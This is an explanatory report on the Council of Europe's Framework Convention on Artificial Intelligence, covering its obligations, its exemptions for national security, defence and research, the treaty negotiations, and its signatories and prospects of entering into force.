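# The Council of Europe's AI Convention and What It Shows About Binding AI Treaties

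## What does the convention require of the countries that join it?

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first treaty on AI written to be legally binding. Countries that join it agree to keep the development and use of AI systems consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but can largely decide how to do so.

### The Council of Europe and the stages of a treaty

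The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organization based in Strasbourg and separate from the European Union. It was founded in 1949 and has 46 member states, 27 of which also belong to the European Union (Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*). The United Kingdom, Ukraine and Norway are among the rest. Every member has joined its best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, and the European Court of Human Rights oversees how they apply it. The Council drafts treaties and each state decides whether to join, whereas the European Union legislates for its members.

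A treaty of this kind goes through several stages before it binds anyone. The Committee of Ministers, in which the member governments sit, adopted the final text on 17 May 2024. The convention opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, and the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union signed that day. Signing shows support but does not oblige a signatory to carry out the treaty. A signatory consents to be bound by ratifying the treaty, which means depositing a formal instrument with the Secretary General of the Council of Europe ("acceptance" and "approval" have the same effect). The treaty enters into force at least three months after enough signatories have ratified it, and they then become its Parties. A country that ratifies later also has to wait, so one that ratified on 10 March would become a Party on 1 July.

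By mid-June 2026 the convention had 21 signatories, according to the Council of Europe (2026), and the European Union had ratified it, but the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* page showed no date of entry into force. The duties described below are not binding until the convention enters into force.

### Why a framework convention

The Council of Europe rarely uses framework conventions. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, traces the choice of one for AI to a December 2020 feasibility study, in which an expert committee compared it with an ordinary convention. An ordinary convention imposes fairly concrete obligations and can give rights directly to people or companies, whereas a framework convention sets binding general principles and leaves states wide choice in how to carry them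 out. The committee thought that detailed rules on AI might be premature and obstruct innovation, and that states would more readily bind themselves to a looser text.

An earlier Council of Europe treaty on data protection, known in its updated form as Convention 108+, is more specific. It gives individuals a right not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing unless their views are taken into account. It also provides for supervisory authorities that can rule on violations and impose administrative sanctions. The AI convention has no equivalent of either provision. Later agreements could add the missing detail, since the preamble refers to possible further instruments on specific issues. Changing the convention itself would be slow, because under Article 28 an amendment takes effect only after every Party has accepted it.

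### What "adopt or maintain" permits

The Council of Europe (2024) published the treaty as number 225 in its treaty series, along with an official commentary called the Explanatory Report. The Council of Europe (2024) says the report helps readers understand the treaty but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

Article 2 defines an AI system as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The drafters took this wording from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that had revised its definition in November 2023. The duties apply to "activities within the lifecycle" of such systems, which cover everything from planning and data collection to retirement, subject to the exemptions in Article 3.

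Most of the convention's later duties depend on a formula in Article 1. Each Party "shall adopt or maintain" suitable legislative, administrative or other measures to carry out the convention, and must grade them by the severity and probability of harm. A government may therefore pass new rules or keep the ones it has, and according to the Explanatory Report either course "may be equally sufficient". The drafters also counted guidance, circulars, court rulings and industry agreements that support self-regulation as possible measures. A country with good data-protection and anti-discrimination law could in principle join without passing any new statutes.

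The drafters still expect each government to begin by assessing the risks that AI poses in a given context and to check that its existing rules are effective enough to address them, though the government makes that judgment itself.

Paragraph 13 of the commentary sets a further limit by stating that the drafters did not intend any provision "to create new human rights or human rights obligations". The convention applies existing human rights to AI, so what a Party must protect depends on which human rights treaties it has accepted. For example, European members must comply with the European Convention on Human Rights, which does not bind Japan.

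### Human rights, democracy and the principles

Article 4 requires each Party to adopt or maintain measures "to ensure" that AI activities are consistent with its human rights obligations. Article 5 is softer, calling for measures that "seek to ensure" that nobody uses AI to undermine democratic institutions, judicial independence or access to justice, and that "seek to protect" democratic processes, including people's ability to form opinions freely. The drafters' examples include cybersecurity measures against foreign interference in elections.

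Articles 6 to 13 set out principles that each Party must implement "in a manner appropriate to its domestic legal system". The wording of the obligation differs from one article to the next.

| Article | Subject | Operative words |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Human dignity and individual autonomy | "adopt or maintain measures to respect" |
| 8 | Transparency and oversight, including the identification of AI-generated content | "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" |
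| 9 | Accountability and responsibility for adverse impacts | "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" |
| 10 | Equality and non-discrimination | "adopt or maintain measures with a view to ensuring"; also measures "aimed at overcoming inequalities" |
| 11 | Privacy and personal data | "adopt or maintain measures to ensure" |
| 12 | Reliability | "take, as appropriate, measures to promote" |
| 13 | Safe innovation, through supervised test environments | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" |

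A Party must achieve a result where the convention says "ensure", but need only make an effort where it says "promote". Article 13 imposes hardly any duty. Even the firmer articles leave open what measures a Party must take. For Article 8, which covers transparency, the drafters mention watermarking AI-generated content and listing the factors a system weighed in reaching a decision. They also let governments balance transparency against trade secrets, privacy and national security.

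### Remedies and notice to the people affected

Articles 14 and 15 come closest to giving individuals a way to challenge a decision. Suppose a welfare office refuses a claim after a scoring system has rated the applicant. Article 14 requires the state to have measures ensuring that relevant information about the system is documented and, where appropriate, given to the applicant. The information must be sufficient for the applicant to contest the decision, and the applicant must have an effective way to complain to a competent authority. Under Article 15, the state "shall ensure" that effective procedural safeguards are available. The drafters suggest human review of the decision, before or after it takes effect, as one such safeguard.

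The convention qualifies its requirements on remedies considerably. A state must provide remedies only "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations". The duty to document covers systems that could "significantly affect human rights", and the right to contest covers decisions "made or substantially informed by" the system. The Explanatory Report lets each Party decide what "significantly" and "substantially" mean. Stoyanova objects that this creates two tiers of harm, whereas human rights law generally requires a remedy for minor interferences as well as grave ones.

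The duty to notify people is even weaker. Each Party "shall seek to ensure", as appropriate for the context, that people know when they are dealing with an AI system and not a human. A chatbot on a government website would probably trigger this duty, but covert police use of AI would not if notice would defeat its purpose. Stoyanova points out that people who never learn that a system was involved cannot challenge it.

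### Managing risk, and the question of bans

Article 16 requires each country to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. These measures must take account of a system's context and intended use, apply throughout its lifecycle, and include monitoring and documentation. "Where appropriate", they must also require testing before a system is first used and after it is significantly modified, and consider the views of people whose rights could be affected.

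Under Article 16(4), the strongest-sounding provision, each Party "shall assess the need for a moratorium or ban" or another suitable response to uses of AI that the Party itself considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A government must consider a ban on such uses but may choose a milder response. The drafters advised governments to reserve bans for unacceptable risks and to include a review procedure so that they could later lift the bans.

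The Council of Europe offers a method for the assessment, called HUDERIA, which its Committee on Artificial Intelligence adopted in November 2024. The user first analyzes the context in which a system will operate, then consults the people it may affect, assesses the likely impacts and draws up a plan to reduce them. HUDERIA is not legally binding, and a Party may meet Article 16 by another method.

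The remaining duties are lighter. Parties must take "due account" of the needs of children and people with disabilities, "seek to ensure" public consultation on important questions about AI, and promote digital skills. Under Article 25, they must also exchange useful information, as appropriate, on AI's effects on rights and democracy, including risks that emerge in research. Parties may protect people more strongly than the convention requires, and members of the European Union continue to apply EU rules among themselves.

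### How enforcement works

Article 26 requires each Party to "establish or designate one or more effective mechanisms to oversee compliance" at the domestic level, and to ensure that they act independently and have the necessary powers, expertise and resources. An existing data-protection authority or human rights institution could do this, as could a unit inside a government body if it is sufficiently separate from the officials it oversees. Stoyanova notes that the drafters do not mention separation from private companies, and that the convention does not connect these bodies to the remedies in Articles 14 and 15.

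Each Party must then report on what it has done, first within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to the Conference of the Parties, which decides their format. At the Conference, representatives of the Parties also discuss problems, exchange information and recommend how to interpret the convention. It has no fixed timetable of meetings, and its recommendations are not legally binding, although the drafters expected Parties to consider them in good faith. The Conference may restrict a country's participation if the Council of Europe has expelled that country for a serious breach of the organization's founding statute, but it cannot do so merely because a Party neglects its duties on AI.

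If two Parties disagree about what the convention means, Article 29 requires them to seek a settlement through negotiation "or any other peaceful means of their choice", which may include the Conference if both consent. A Party can leave at any time without giving reasons. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so three to four months after the Party gives notice.

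The AI convention has no court of its own, no inspectors and no penalties. The European Court of Human Rights could still apply its principles indirectly to Council of Europe members, because the Court regularly consults other Council of Europe treaties when it interprets the European Convention on Human Rights. It could do so in a case about privacy or fair trial, for example. When Stoyanova wrote in 2025, the Court had not yet decided a case about harm from an AI system; its nearest judgments concerned mass surveillance and facial recognition. Signatories outside Europe, such as Canada and Japan, are beyond its jurisdiction.

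### Are the duties too vague to enforce?

In SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention*, Francesca Fanucci, a legal expert at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, called the convention's principles and obligations "so overbroad and fraught with caveats" that their legal certainty and enforceability are in serious doubt.

Stoyanova answers part of this charge by comparing the convention with the European Union's AI Act, a much more detailed law that sorts AI systems by level of risk, and argues that abstract wording need not mean weaker obligations. Precise categories allow a regulated body to argue that its system falls outside them. For example, a system that helps officials examine asylum claims is on the Act's list of sensitive uses, yet it can avoid the "high-risk" label and its duties if it performs only a "narrow procedural task" or does preparatory work for a human assessment. The convention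 has no such sorting step. Its general duties and principles apply to every system that meets the definition and falls within its scope, and courts can draw on them as human rights law develops.

The argument holds better for Articles 4 to 11 than for the articles on remedies, which set thresholds of their own. Stoyanova sees the same difficulty with the word "significantly" in those articles as she does in the AI Act. She also concedes that Article 4 adds little precision to existing human rights law, and that Article 16 switches between "risks", "adverse impacts" and "potential impacts" without explaining how they differ.

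The comparison also does not address Fanucci's point about enforcement. The AI Act binds companies and public bodies directly, whereas the convention binds only states, and each state decides for itself what the open terms mean. If a Party reads "significantly" so narrowly that hardly any system qualifies, the other Parties can raise the matter at the Conference and recommend a broader reading, but they cannot impose one.

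## Which uses of AI does the convention leave out?

Article 3 applies the convention to every activity in the lifecycle of an AI system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but limits the duties in four ways. A Party need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security. The convention does not cover national defence or most research on systems that are not yet available for use. It covers private companies but lets each Party choose how to deal with them.

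These limits depend on who is doing what with a system, so all of them can apply to a single model. Suppose a company builds a model that estimates from a person's writing how likely they are to be lying.

| Who is using the model | Rule | What the convention requires |
|---|---|---|
| A welfare office, to check claims | Article 3(1)(a) | All relevant duties apply, even if a contractor runs the model |
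| The company, selling it to consumers as an app | Article 3(1)(b) | The state must address the risks but chooses the means |
| An intelligence agency, to assess informants | Article 3(2) | The state may leave the convention aside, but its other international obligations remain |
| An army, to question prisoners | Article 3(4) | Nothing, though other international law still applies |
| The company's researchers, before release | Article 3(3) | Very little, unless the tests themselves could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law |

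### Public bodies and their contractors

The welfare office is the simplest case because it is a "public authority", which the Council of Europe's Explanatory Report defines as any public-law body at any level, down to a municipality, as well as private persons who exercise official authority. The convention still applies if the office hires a firm to run the checks, because Article 3(1)(a) also covers private actors working on an authority's behalf.

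Stoyanova notes that this follows the general international rules on when a state is responsible for private conduct. She expects some disagreement over borderline cases, since the meaning of "public powers" is not settled. A charity that houses refugees with state money might be one such case.

### Private companies

When the company sells its app to consumers, it is not acting for a public authority. The state must still "address risks and impacts" from the app in a way that fits the convention's object and purpose. It can either apply the convention's principles and obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Under paragraph 29 of the commentary, the state must do more than acknowledge the risks, but it does not necessarily have to legislate. "Administrative and voluntary measures" can suffice, so the state could in principle rely on a code of conduct that app makers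 sign voluntarily.

In *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, Babická and Giacomin (2024) point out that neither the treaty nor the commentary explains what would make such measures appropriate. They are from the International Commission of Jurists, a human rights organization, and think the gap undermines legal certainty in the sector that develops much of the world's AI. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart, and compares the duty to the one European states already have under the European Convention on Human Rights to protect people from harm by private parties.

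A Party cannot exclude the private sector entirely. Article 34 forbids all reservations except one for federal states, and each Party's periodic reports must cover what it has done about companies. Each Party must also declare its chosen approach to the private sector when it signs or ratifies, and may amend that declaration later. The drafters expected governments that start with "other appropriate measures" to develop their approach over time.

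The Dutch Treaty Database, whose latest entry dates from June 2026, lists declarations from three of the 21 signatories. In September 2024, Norway declared without qualification that it "shall apply the principles and obligations" to private actors. Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" in May 2025 but did not name any. When the European Union ratified the convention in May 2026, it declared that it would apply the principles and obligations to companies that market or use AI systems in the Union "through the implementation of" its AI Act.

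The EU's promise is less complete than Norway's, because a company whose product falls outside the AI Act's stricter risk categories may have few obligations under that law. The EU's declaration says that other EU law may also contribute, and the EU's data-protection and anti-discrimination rules could cover some of what the Act leaves out. Ukraine's declaration gives other Parties almost no information, even though the drafters required declarations for "legal certainty and transparency".

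The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and Israel had made no declaration, and they do not have to make one until they ratify. The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from national parliaments, regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

### Research before release

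Article 3(3) exempts research and development on AI systems "not yet made available for use", unless testing or similar activities could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The exemption covers a company's researchers when they try their model on invented letters, but probably not when they run it on real benefit claims and officials see the scores. Articles 13 and 25, on supervised test environments and the exchange of information about risks, apply even to exempt research.

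Babická and Giacomin object that the exemption removes an early check, so developers could build systems that violate rights by default. They also find no method in the text for deciding which tests are harmful. The commentary answers part of the objection, since systems that become available should in principle comply with the convention "including in regard to their design and development". If a model learns from its training data to rate immigrants as less honest, the state cannot ignore that flaw after release merely because it arose during development.

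That answer does not help with systems that their developers never release. The convention does not define "made available for use", so it is unclear whether a company that lets only its own staff use a model has made it available.

### National defence

The convention exempts defence in one sentence: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention." The drafters took the wording from Article 1(d) of the Council of Europe's Statute, its founding treaty, which excludes the same matters from the organization's work. They wrote in the commentary that international law still covers military AI. An army that uses the lie-scoring model on prisoners must therefore obey the law of armed conflict and any human rights treaties that apply, but it has no obligations under the AI convention.

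Babická and Giacomin argue that the Statute did not require such a complete exclusion. The Statute also makes the Council of Europe responsible for human rights, and the European Convention on Human Rights lets states suspend some rights in wartime, which would be unnecessary if it did not apply to war at all. They also worry about military technology that is later put to civilian use. Article 3(4) is less of an obstacle in those cases, because a welfare office that buys a former army system is not dealing with a matter of national defence.

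### How wide is the national security exemption?

A Party "shall not be required" to apply the convention to national security activities, but it may choose to. If it doesn't, its intelligence agency can use the lie-scoring model without the documentation, risk management and independent oversight that the welfare office must have. The exemption comes "with the understanding that" the agency complies with international law, including human rights law, and respects democratic institutions. This reads more like a reminder than a condition, because the clause on federal states uses "provided that" to set a firm condition.

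Paragraph 32 of the commentary limits the exemption to activities that relate to national security. If a security agency and a welfare office use the same dual-use model, the exemption therefore covers only the agency's use. The convention also applies to regular police work, including work on threats to public security, as long as national security interests "are not at stake". A government could treat much of its counter-terrorism policing as either exempt or covered.

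The exemption is also wide in other ways. Neither the treaty nor the commentary defines national security "interests". An activity need only be "related to" protecting those interests, and it is exempt no matter who carries it out, including a private contractor working for the agency.

Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the main treaty on trade in goods, lets a government take action "which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests" (quoted in the Jean Monnet Program's *Security Exceptions*, 2025). The words "it considers" seem to let the government judge its own case. Article 3(2) of the AI convention has no such words, although the drafters used them in Article 16(4), on bans. On its wording, then, whether an activity relates to national security is a question of fact, and a government can get it wrong. But the GATT exception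 is stricter in other ways, because the interests must be "essential" and the government must consider its action "necessary".

The greater difference is who can check a state's security claim. Ukraine challenged Russian limits on the transit of Ukrainian goods to Central Asia, and Russia replied that a World Trade Organization panel had no jurisdiction over its security measures. The panel rejected that argument in 2019, according to the American Society of International Law. It held that Article XXI(b)(iii), which covers war and other emergencies in international relations, is "not totally 'self-judging'", as quoted in the International Economic Law and Policy Blog's *The Russia – Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), so the panel could examine whether such an emergency existed.

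Because the Parties to the AI convention choose how to settle their disputes, a government that applies the national security exemption too broadly faces a ruling from an international tribunal only if it agrees to one. The United States, a signatory, may well insist on judging for itself whether the exemption applies. In the trade system, it "stands largely alone" in holding that the GATT's security exception, Article XXI(b), is wholly self-judging, according to Akin Gump's *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*.

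### Which courts can still review an intelligence agency?

European states remain answerable to the European Court of Human Rights for what their intelligence agencies do. In *Big Brother Watch v United Kingdom*, journalists and human rights organizations challenged British surveillance programs after disclosures by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency. In its May 2021 judgment, summarized in the Court's *UK surveillance regime* (2021), the Grand Chamber allowed states wide discretion over national security and held that intercepting communications in bulk is not unlawful in itself.

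The Court nonetheless required "end-to-end safeguards". The authorities must assess whether each stage is necessary and proportionate, an independent body must authorize the operation at the outset, and the operation must be subject to supervision and independent review afterward. The British system fell short because a government minister approved the warrants, the applications omitted the categories of search terms, and search terms linked to a particular person needed no prior approval. The Court found violations of the rights to privacy and freedom of expression. By 12 votes to 5, it accepted the British rules on requesting intercepted material from foreign agencies.

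A European agency that ran the lie-scoring model over intercepted messages could face similar scrutiny, though perhaps much too late for the people affected. The Court received the first application in the case in September 2013 and gave its final judgment almost eight years later, after Britain had replaced the law at issue. The convention's duties on risk management would apply before and during use, so exempting intelligence agencies from them matters even in Europe.

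Of the signatories outside the Court's jurisdiction, only Uruguay is subject to another regional human rights court, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights. The other four, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United States, have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty, but the committee that monitors it cannot issue binding judgments.

### The objection from civil society and the governments' reply

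The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) made this difference between European and other states central to its case against the exemption. It represented the Conference of INGOs (CINGO), the Council of Europe's assembly of nongovernmental organizations, during the negotiations. Existing human rights law lets governments restrict certain rights for national security, but they must base the restriction in law and show that it is necessary and proportionate. In *Limitations Related To National Security In CoE Framework Convention on AI*, CINGO concludes from this that a treaty covering the same rights has no reason to exempt national security entirely.

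It proposed that the convention either omit national security and leave national courts to balance it against human rights, or name it only as a ground for lawful, necessary and proportionate restrictions. According to ECNL, seven other organizations endorsed the position, including Access Now and AlgorithmWatch. In March 2024 a wider coalition repeated the demand in ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (2024) and also asked for equal coverage of public and private bodies.

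The governments answer in the commentary that the exemption does not free anyone from human rights law. Agencies must still follow the treaties that bind their states, and the commentary lists requirements close to CINGO's second proposal: a basis in law, necessity and proportionality. CINGO had anticipated this argument and replied that the European Convention on Human Rights would not bind non-European countries unless the AI convention itself incorporated the core standards. The final text refers only to "applicable" international law, so it does not extend those standards to Japan or the United States.

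The exemption removes the convention's main contribution, which is a set of practical duties such as documenting systems and managing their risks. The reply is correct that the exemption doesn't take away any existing rights.

The European Union also cites the limits of its own powers. Under the EU treaties, national security is the sole responsibility of each member state, and the AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for that purpose. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2025)265* (2025), which reproduces the reasoning in the proposal for EU ratification, concludes that the European Commission should neither discuss national security uses of AI at the Conference of the Parties nor take a position on them there. The Conference's largest member would therefore not take part in questioning overbroad uses of the exemption in the only forum the convention provides for doing so.

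### Did the Council of Europe have to exempt national security?

The Council of Europe's data protection treaty, *Convention 108+* (2018), suggests that the AI convention did not have to leave out security and defence. It applies to data processing in both the public and private sectors, with no general exemption for either field. Article 11 allows exceptions only to listed provisions, such as those on telling people about the processing and giving them access to their data. Each exception must have a basis in law, respect the essence of fundamental rights, and be necessary and proportionate. The article allows no exceptions to the duties to process data lawfully and to provide remedies.

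For national security and defence, a government may also exempt data processing from international evaluation and remove the national data-protection authority's powers to investigate and impose sanctions. Even then, the processing must remain subject to "independent and effective review and supervision" under national law. CTIVD (2021), the Dutch committee that reviews the intelligence services, stressed that exceptions may never weaken that oversight.

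The commentary on the original 1981 treaty also explained "State security" as protecting national sovereignty against internal or external threats, including protection of the state's international relations, according to the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*. That explanation is broad, but the AI convention offers none.

Convention 108+ also weakens the argument from the Statute, because it covers data processing for defence purposes despite being drafted under the same clause on national defence. If the intelligence agency's lie-scoring model processed personal data, Convention 108+ would apply to it in any country bound by that treaty, whether or not the AI convention did.

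The precedent has weaknesses. Wetzling and Dietrich (2021), in *Report on the need for a Guidance note on Art 11*, called Convention 108+ the only binding data-protection agreement that covers national security and defence, but they found some of its exceptions "remarkably broad". Convention 108+ has also not entered into force. In May 2026, eight years after its adoption, it had 34 of the 38 ratifications it needed (Council of Europe, *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+*, 2026). The Council of Europe committee responsible for the treaty has acknowledged that states may have struggled to write the limits on exceptions into national law, which often meant amending legislation in other areas. Other causes may have added to the delay, but governments that wanted a quick AI treaty had some reason to avoid the same task.

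## Why was the convention narrowed, and did that bring more countries in?

Negotiators gave up direct coverage of companies largely so the United States could sign, and they exempted national security largely because European Union governments insisted on it. Early drafts had covered companies and given people named rights when an AI system affected them. By October 2026 the weaker text had 21 signatories but only one ratification, the European Union's.

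Governments' negotiating positions remain confidential, so accounts of the talks rest on drafts, leaks and interviews. Hoxtell (2025) gives the fullest account in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*. Hoxtell interviewed seven people in July and August 2025, including a government participant, a European Commission representative, and one representative each from civil society and the private sector. All spoke anonymously, more than a year after the talks ended, and some of what they reported about American motives came from people on other delegations.

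### How the talks unfolded

The expert committee behind the December 2020 feasibility study held a public consultation in spring 2021. The more than 200 participants broadly supported a binding treaty, but they already disagreed about whether it should regulate companies directly. In January 2022 a new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over, and in June the Committee of Ministers instructed it to negotiate a treaty. All 46 member states could vote in the new committee, while the United States, Canada and Japan took part as non-voting observers.

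The committee's chair proposed a first draft that same month, but the EU was not ready to negotiate. Its lawmakers were still working on the AI Act, and the Commission, which was to speak for all EU countries, had no mandate. According to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began only in spring 2023. The committee finished the text in March 2024 and the Committee of Ministers adopted it that May, so governments had about a year to settle the hardest questions.

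### What disappeared from the drafts

The Council of Europe's *Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a restricted document that later leaked, applied to AI systems "regardless of whether these activities are undertaken by public or private actors". The Council of Europe's *Revised Zero Draft [Framework] Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), from January, kept those words. It also required governments to ensure that companies using AI in essential fields, such as health, housing and finance, met their existing legal duties on human rights.

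In July the Council of Europe's *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) dropped the words about public and private actors from its scope article. The chair had proposed the new article, and the committee had not yet discussed it. By December the negotiators had three rival versions, which the Council of Europe published without naming the governments behind them.

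| Version | Private companies | National security and defence | People affected by AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Same coverage as public bodies | Defence outside the treaty; security a possible ground for restricting some rights | Right to human review and right to know that one is dealing with AI |
| January 2023 | Same coverage as public bodies | Defence outside the treaty | Both rights |
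| July 2023 | No mention in the scope article | No exclusion in the scope article; exceptions to the principles where existing law allows them | Right to know; general "safeguards" instead of human review |
| December 2023 | Three options | Four options on security; proposal to exclude defence | Duty to notify instead of a right to know |
| Final text | Each Party chooses how to address the risks | Exemption for security; defence outside the treaty | Each Party "shall seek to ensure" notification |

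The first of the three December options covered any activity by a public or private body that could interfere with rights. Option B applied the convention to public authorities and their contractors, while governments would only have been asked to "take appropriate steps" about other companies. Option C covered everyone in principle but let governments deal with private companies "progressively". The final text is closest to Option B but adds the private-sector declaration.

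The drafters removed the named rights in two steps. The June 2022 draft would have required governments to guarantee a right to human review of any decision affecting a person's rights that an AI system made or substantially informed. The July 2023 draft replaced this with a general reference to safeguards, and the December draft turned the right to know into a duty on governments to see that people are notified. In a joint statement published by Digitale Gesellschaft (2023), a Swiss digital rights group, civil society organizations had asked that the convention respect rights established in other treaties "and not reformulate them as mere principles".

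The first draft would also have banned public authorities from using biometrics to identify people, categorize them or infer their emotions, and banned anyone from using certain kinds of social scoring to decide who gets essential services. These bans were gone by January 2023, before serious negotiations started, so their removal was not a concession in the later dispute over companies.

### The dispute over companies

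The negotiators argued over how to apply the convention's obligations to private companies. An opt-in would cover companies only if their government chose to include them, while an opt-out would cover them by default but let their government exempt them.

The United States wanted the opt-in, and Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed it. American officials said from the beginning that they could accept binding rules only on public uses of AI, including use by government contractors. Hoxtell's interviewees attributed this position to the state of American law. Congress was still debating whether and how to regulate AI, and President Biden's executive order applied mostly to federal agencies. The American negotiators did not want to promise other countries that the United States would regulate companies in ways Congress had not enacted. They still wanted a treaty because it could build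 agreement among democracies on how governments should use AI and help in the rivalry with China.

The Commission wanted the opt-out, arguing that AI could threaten human rights whether a public body or a company used it, and the AI Act was going to regulate both. But the Act also made it easier for the EU to compromise, because a weak convention would not loosen the rules inside the Union. Many EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, also thought that having many members mattered more than an ambitious text. According to Hoxtell, European negotiators came to believe that a more global treaty would have to be less prescriptive.

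The negotiators adopted the opt-in, but the Commission secured a requirement that each Party declare its approach to companies. The term "opt-in" slightly overstates the American success, because governments must address the risks from companies whether or not they opt in. Hoxtell also credits the Commission's resistance with bringing government contractors into the treaty. That seems doubtful, because the same study reports that the United States had little objection to including them, and even the narrowest option in the December 2023 draft covered them.

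Companies themselves did little lobbying in the talks. Meta, Microsoft, IBM and others took part, but they saw early on that the treaty would create no new direct obligations for them. Their attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after the July 2023 draft came out.

### Why the EU insisted on exempting national security

The Commission's original proposal for the AI Act excluded military uses but did not expressly exclude national security. EU governments insisted on excluding both, and then gave the Commission no mandate to include national security in the convention.

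US officials wanted the convention to cover national security, according to Hoxtell. They expected it to be open to any government, and thought that binding rules for security agencies would keep out countries that abuse human rights, such as China, unless they accepted the rules. The officials eventually gave way. This account of their reasoning depends on two interviews, with the government participant and the civil society representative. It is somewhat surprising, given how firmly the United States insists on judging its own security interests in trade disputes. One of the December 2023 options would have reconciled the two positions by keeping security activities within the convention while letting each Party take the measures "that it determines are necessary".

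The exemption also became looser in the last three months of talks. Three of the four December options exempted only "essential" national security interests, and only "if" the activities complied with international law. The text that the negotiators completed in March, in the Council of Europe's *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024), exempts all national security interests "with the understanding that" the activities comply. This reference to international law is weaker than the wording in those three options, though Hoxtell counts it as a victory for civil society.

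### Who took part in the drafting

Only governments could take part in the drafting group that wrote the treaty. The 68 representatives of civil society, academia and industry could attend the committee's plenary sessions, but they could not consult their own members about the drafting group's documents because these were confidential. They also had little time to comment on the drafts they received. According to Hoxtell, civil society groups often had to repeat their written comments aloud to make sure the committee had noticed them.

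Officials defended the closed group by saying it was faster and, after a series of leaks, the only way to have candid discussions. The Commission at first preferred open drafting but relented after some EU governments sided with the United States and the United Kingdom. Hoxtell concludes that the arrangement went against the committee's terms of reference, which called for meaningful participation by civil society.

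Open drafting might not have produced a stronger treaty. The American position on companies followed from domestic law, and the European position on security followed from the Commission's mandate. Campaigners could not have changed either by taking part in the drafting. Even the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which had always wanted the treaty to cover private actors, did not get its way.

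Civil society groups did win some changes, mostly in the Explanatory Report, such as language on environmental impact. Hoxtell also credits them with the risk and impact assessments in Article 16. But the Council of Europe's first draft, from June 2022, already had a stronger requirement that every Party adopt an assessment method based on a model in the treaty's appendix. The Council's HUDERIA method, by contrast, is voluntary. At most, the groups helped preserve part of the original requirement.

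### Who has signed

The convention opened for signature in September 2024 and gained ten signatories that day. On 23 October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21: the European Union, 15 Council of Europe member states, and five other countries. Canada and Japan signed in February 2025, Switzerland in March and Uruguay in September. The four countries that have signed since then, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Armenia, North Macedonia and Albania, are all Council of Europe members.

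Eleven non-member countries helped negotiate the treaty, according to Data Phoenix. Of these, Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay have signed, while Argentina, Australia, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Mexico and Peru have not. China, India and Russia did not take part in the negotiations. Non-member countries that did not take part cannot join yet, because Article 31 allows the Committee of Ministers to invite them only after the convention enters into force, and only if every Party agrees. Some, including Brazil, Ghana and South Korea, have expressed interest in becoming observers at the Council's AI committee, Hoxtell reports.

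No EU country has signed for itself. The European Commission negotiated under Article 216(1) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which lets the Union conclude an agreement that is "likely to affect common rules or alter their scope". Those rules are mainly in the AI Act. Where an agreement would affect such rules, EU law gives only the Union the power to conclude it, so that members cannot make conflicting commitments to other countries. The exemption for national security probably made it easier for the Union to join alone, since each member state is responsible for its own national security.

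The EU's single ratification will commit 27 countries. If each of them is counted separately, the signatures cover 47 countries, which is why some published totals are much higher than 21.

### When could the convention enter into force?

Under Article 30, the convention needs ratifications from five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states. The June 2022 draft required six, including at least four member states.

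The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states. The EU counts toward the five but not the three, because it is not a member. The convention therefore needs four more ratifications, including at least three from the 19 member states outside the EU, of which fifteen have signed. If four signatories, including three of those fifteen, ratified before the end of December 2026, the convention would enter into force on 1 April 2027, after the waiting period of at least three months. A later fifth ratification would delay entry into force.

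The Dutch Treaty Database shows no ratification of the convention by the United Kingdom or Norway, and France has not signed it separately. Some web pages nonetheless describe the convention as already in force. An update to *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024) announced that the convention would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by countries including the United Kingdom, France and Norway.

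At the opening ceremony, the Council's Secretary General, Marija Pejčinović Burić, said she hoped the signatures would "be followed quickly by ratifications", Eunews reported. Three well-known Council of Europe conventions each took two and a half to three and a half years to enter into force.

| Convention | Opened for signature | Ratifications needed (from member states) | Entry into force | Months |
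|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oviedo (biomedicine) | April 1997 | 5 (4) | December 1999 | 32 |
| Budapest (cybercrime) | November 2001 | 5 (3) | July 2004 | 31 |
| Istanbul (violence against women) | May 2011 | 10 (8) | August 2014 | 39 |
| Artificial intelligence | September 2024 | 5 (3) | April 2027 at the earliest | At least 31 |

The Council has sometimes moved faster. For example, its 2015 protocol on preventing terrorism entered into force after 20 months, according to a Council treaty list.

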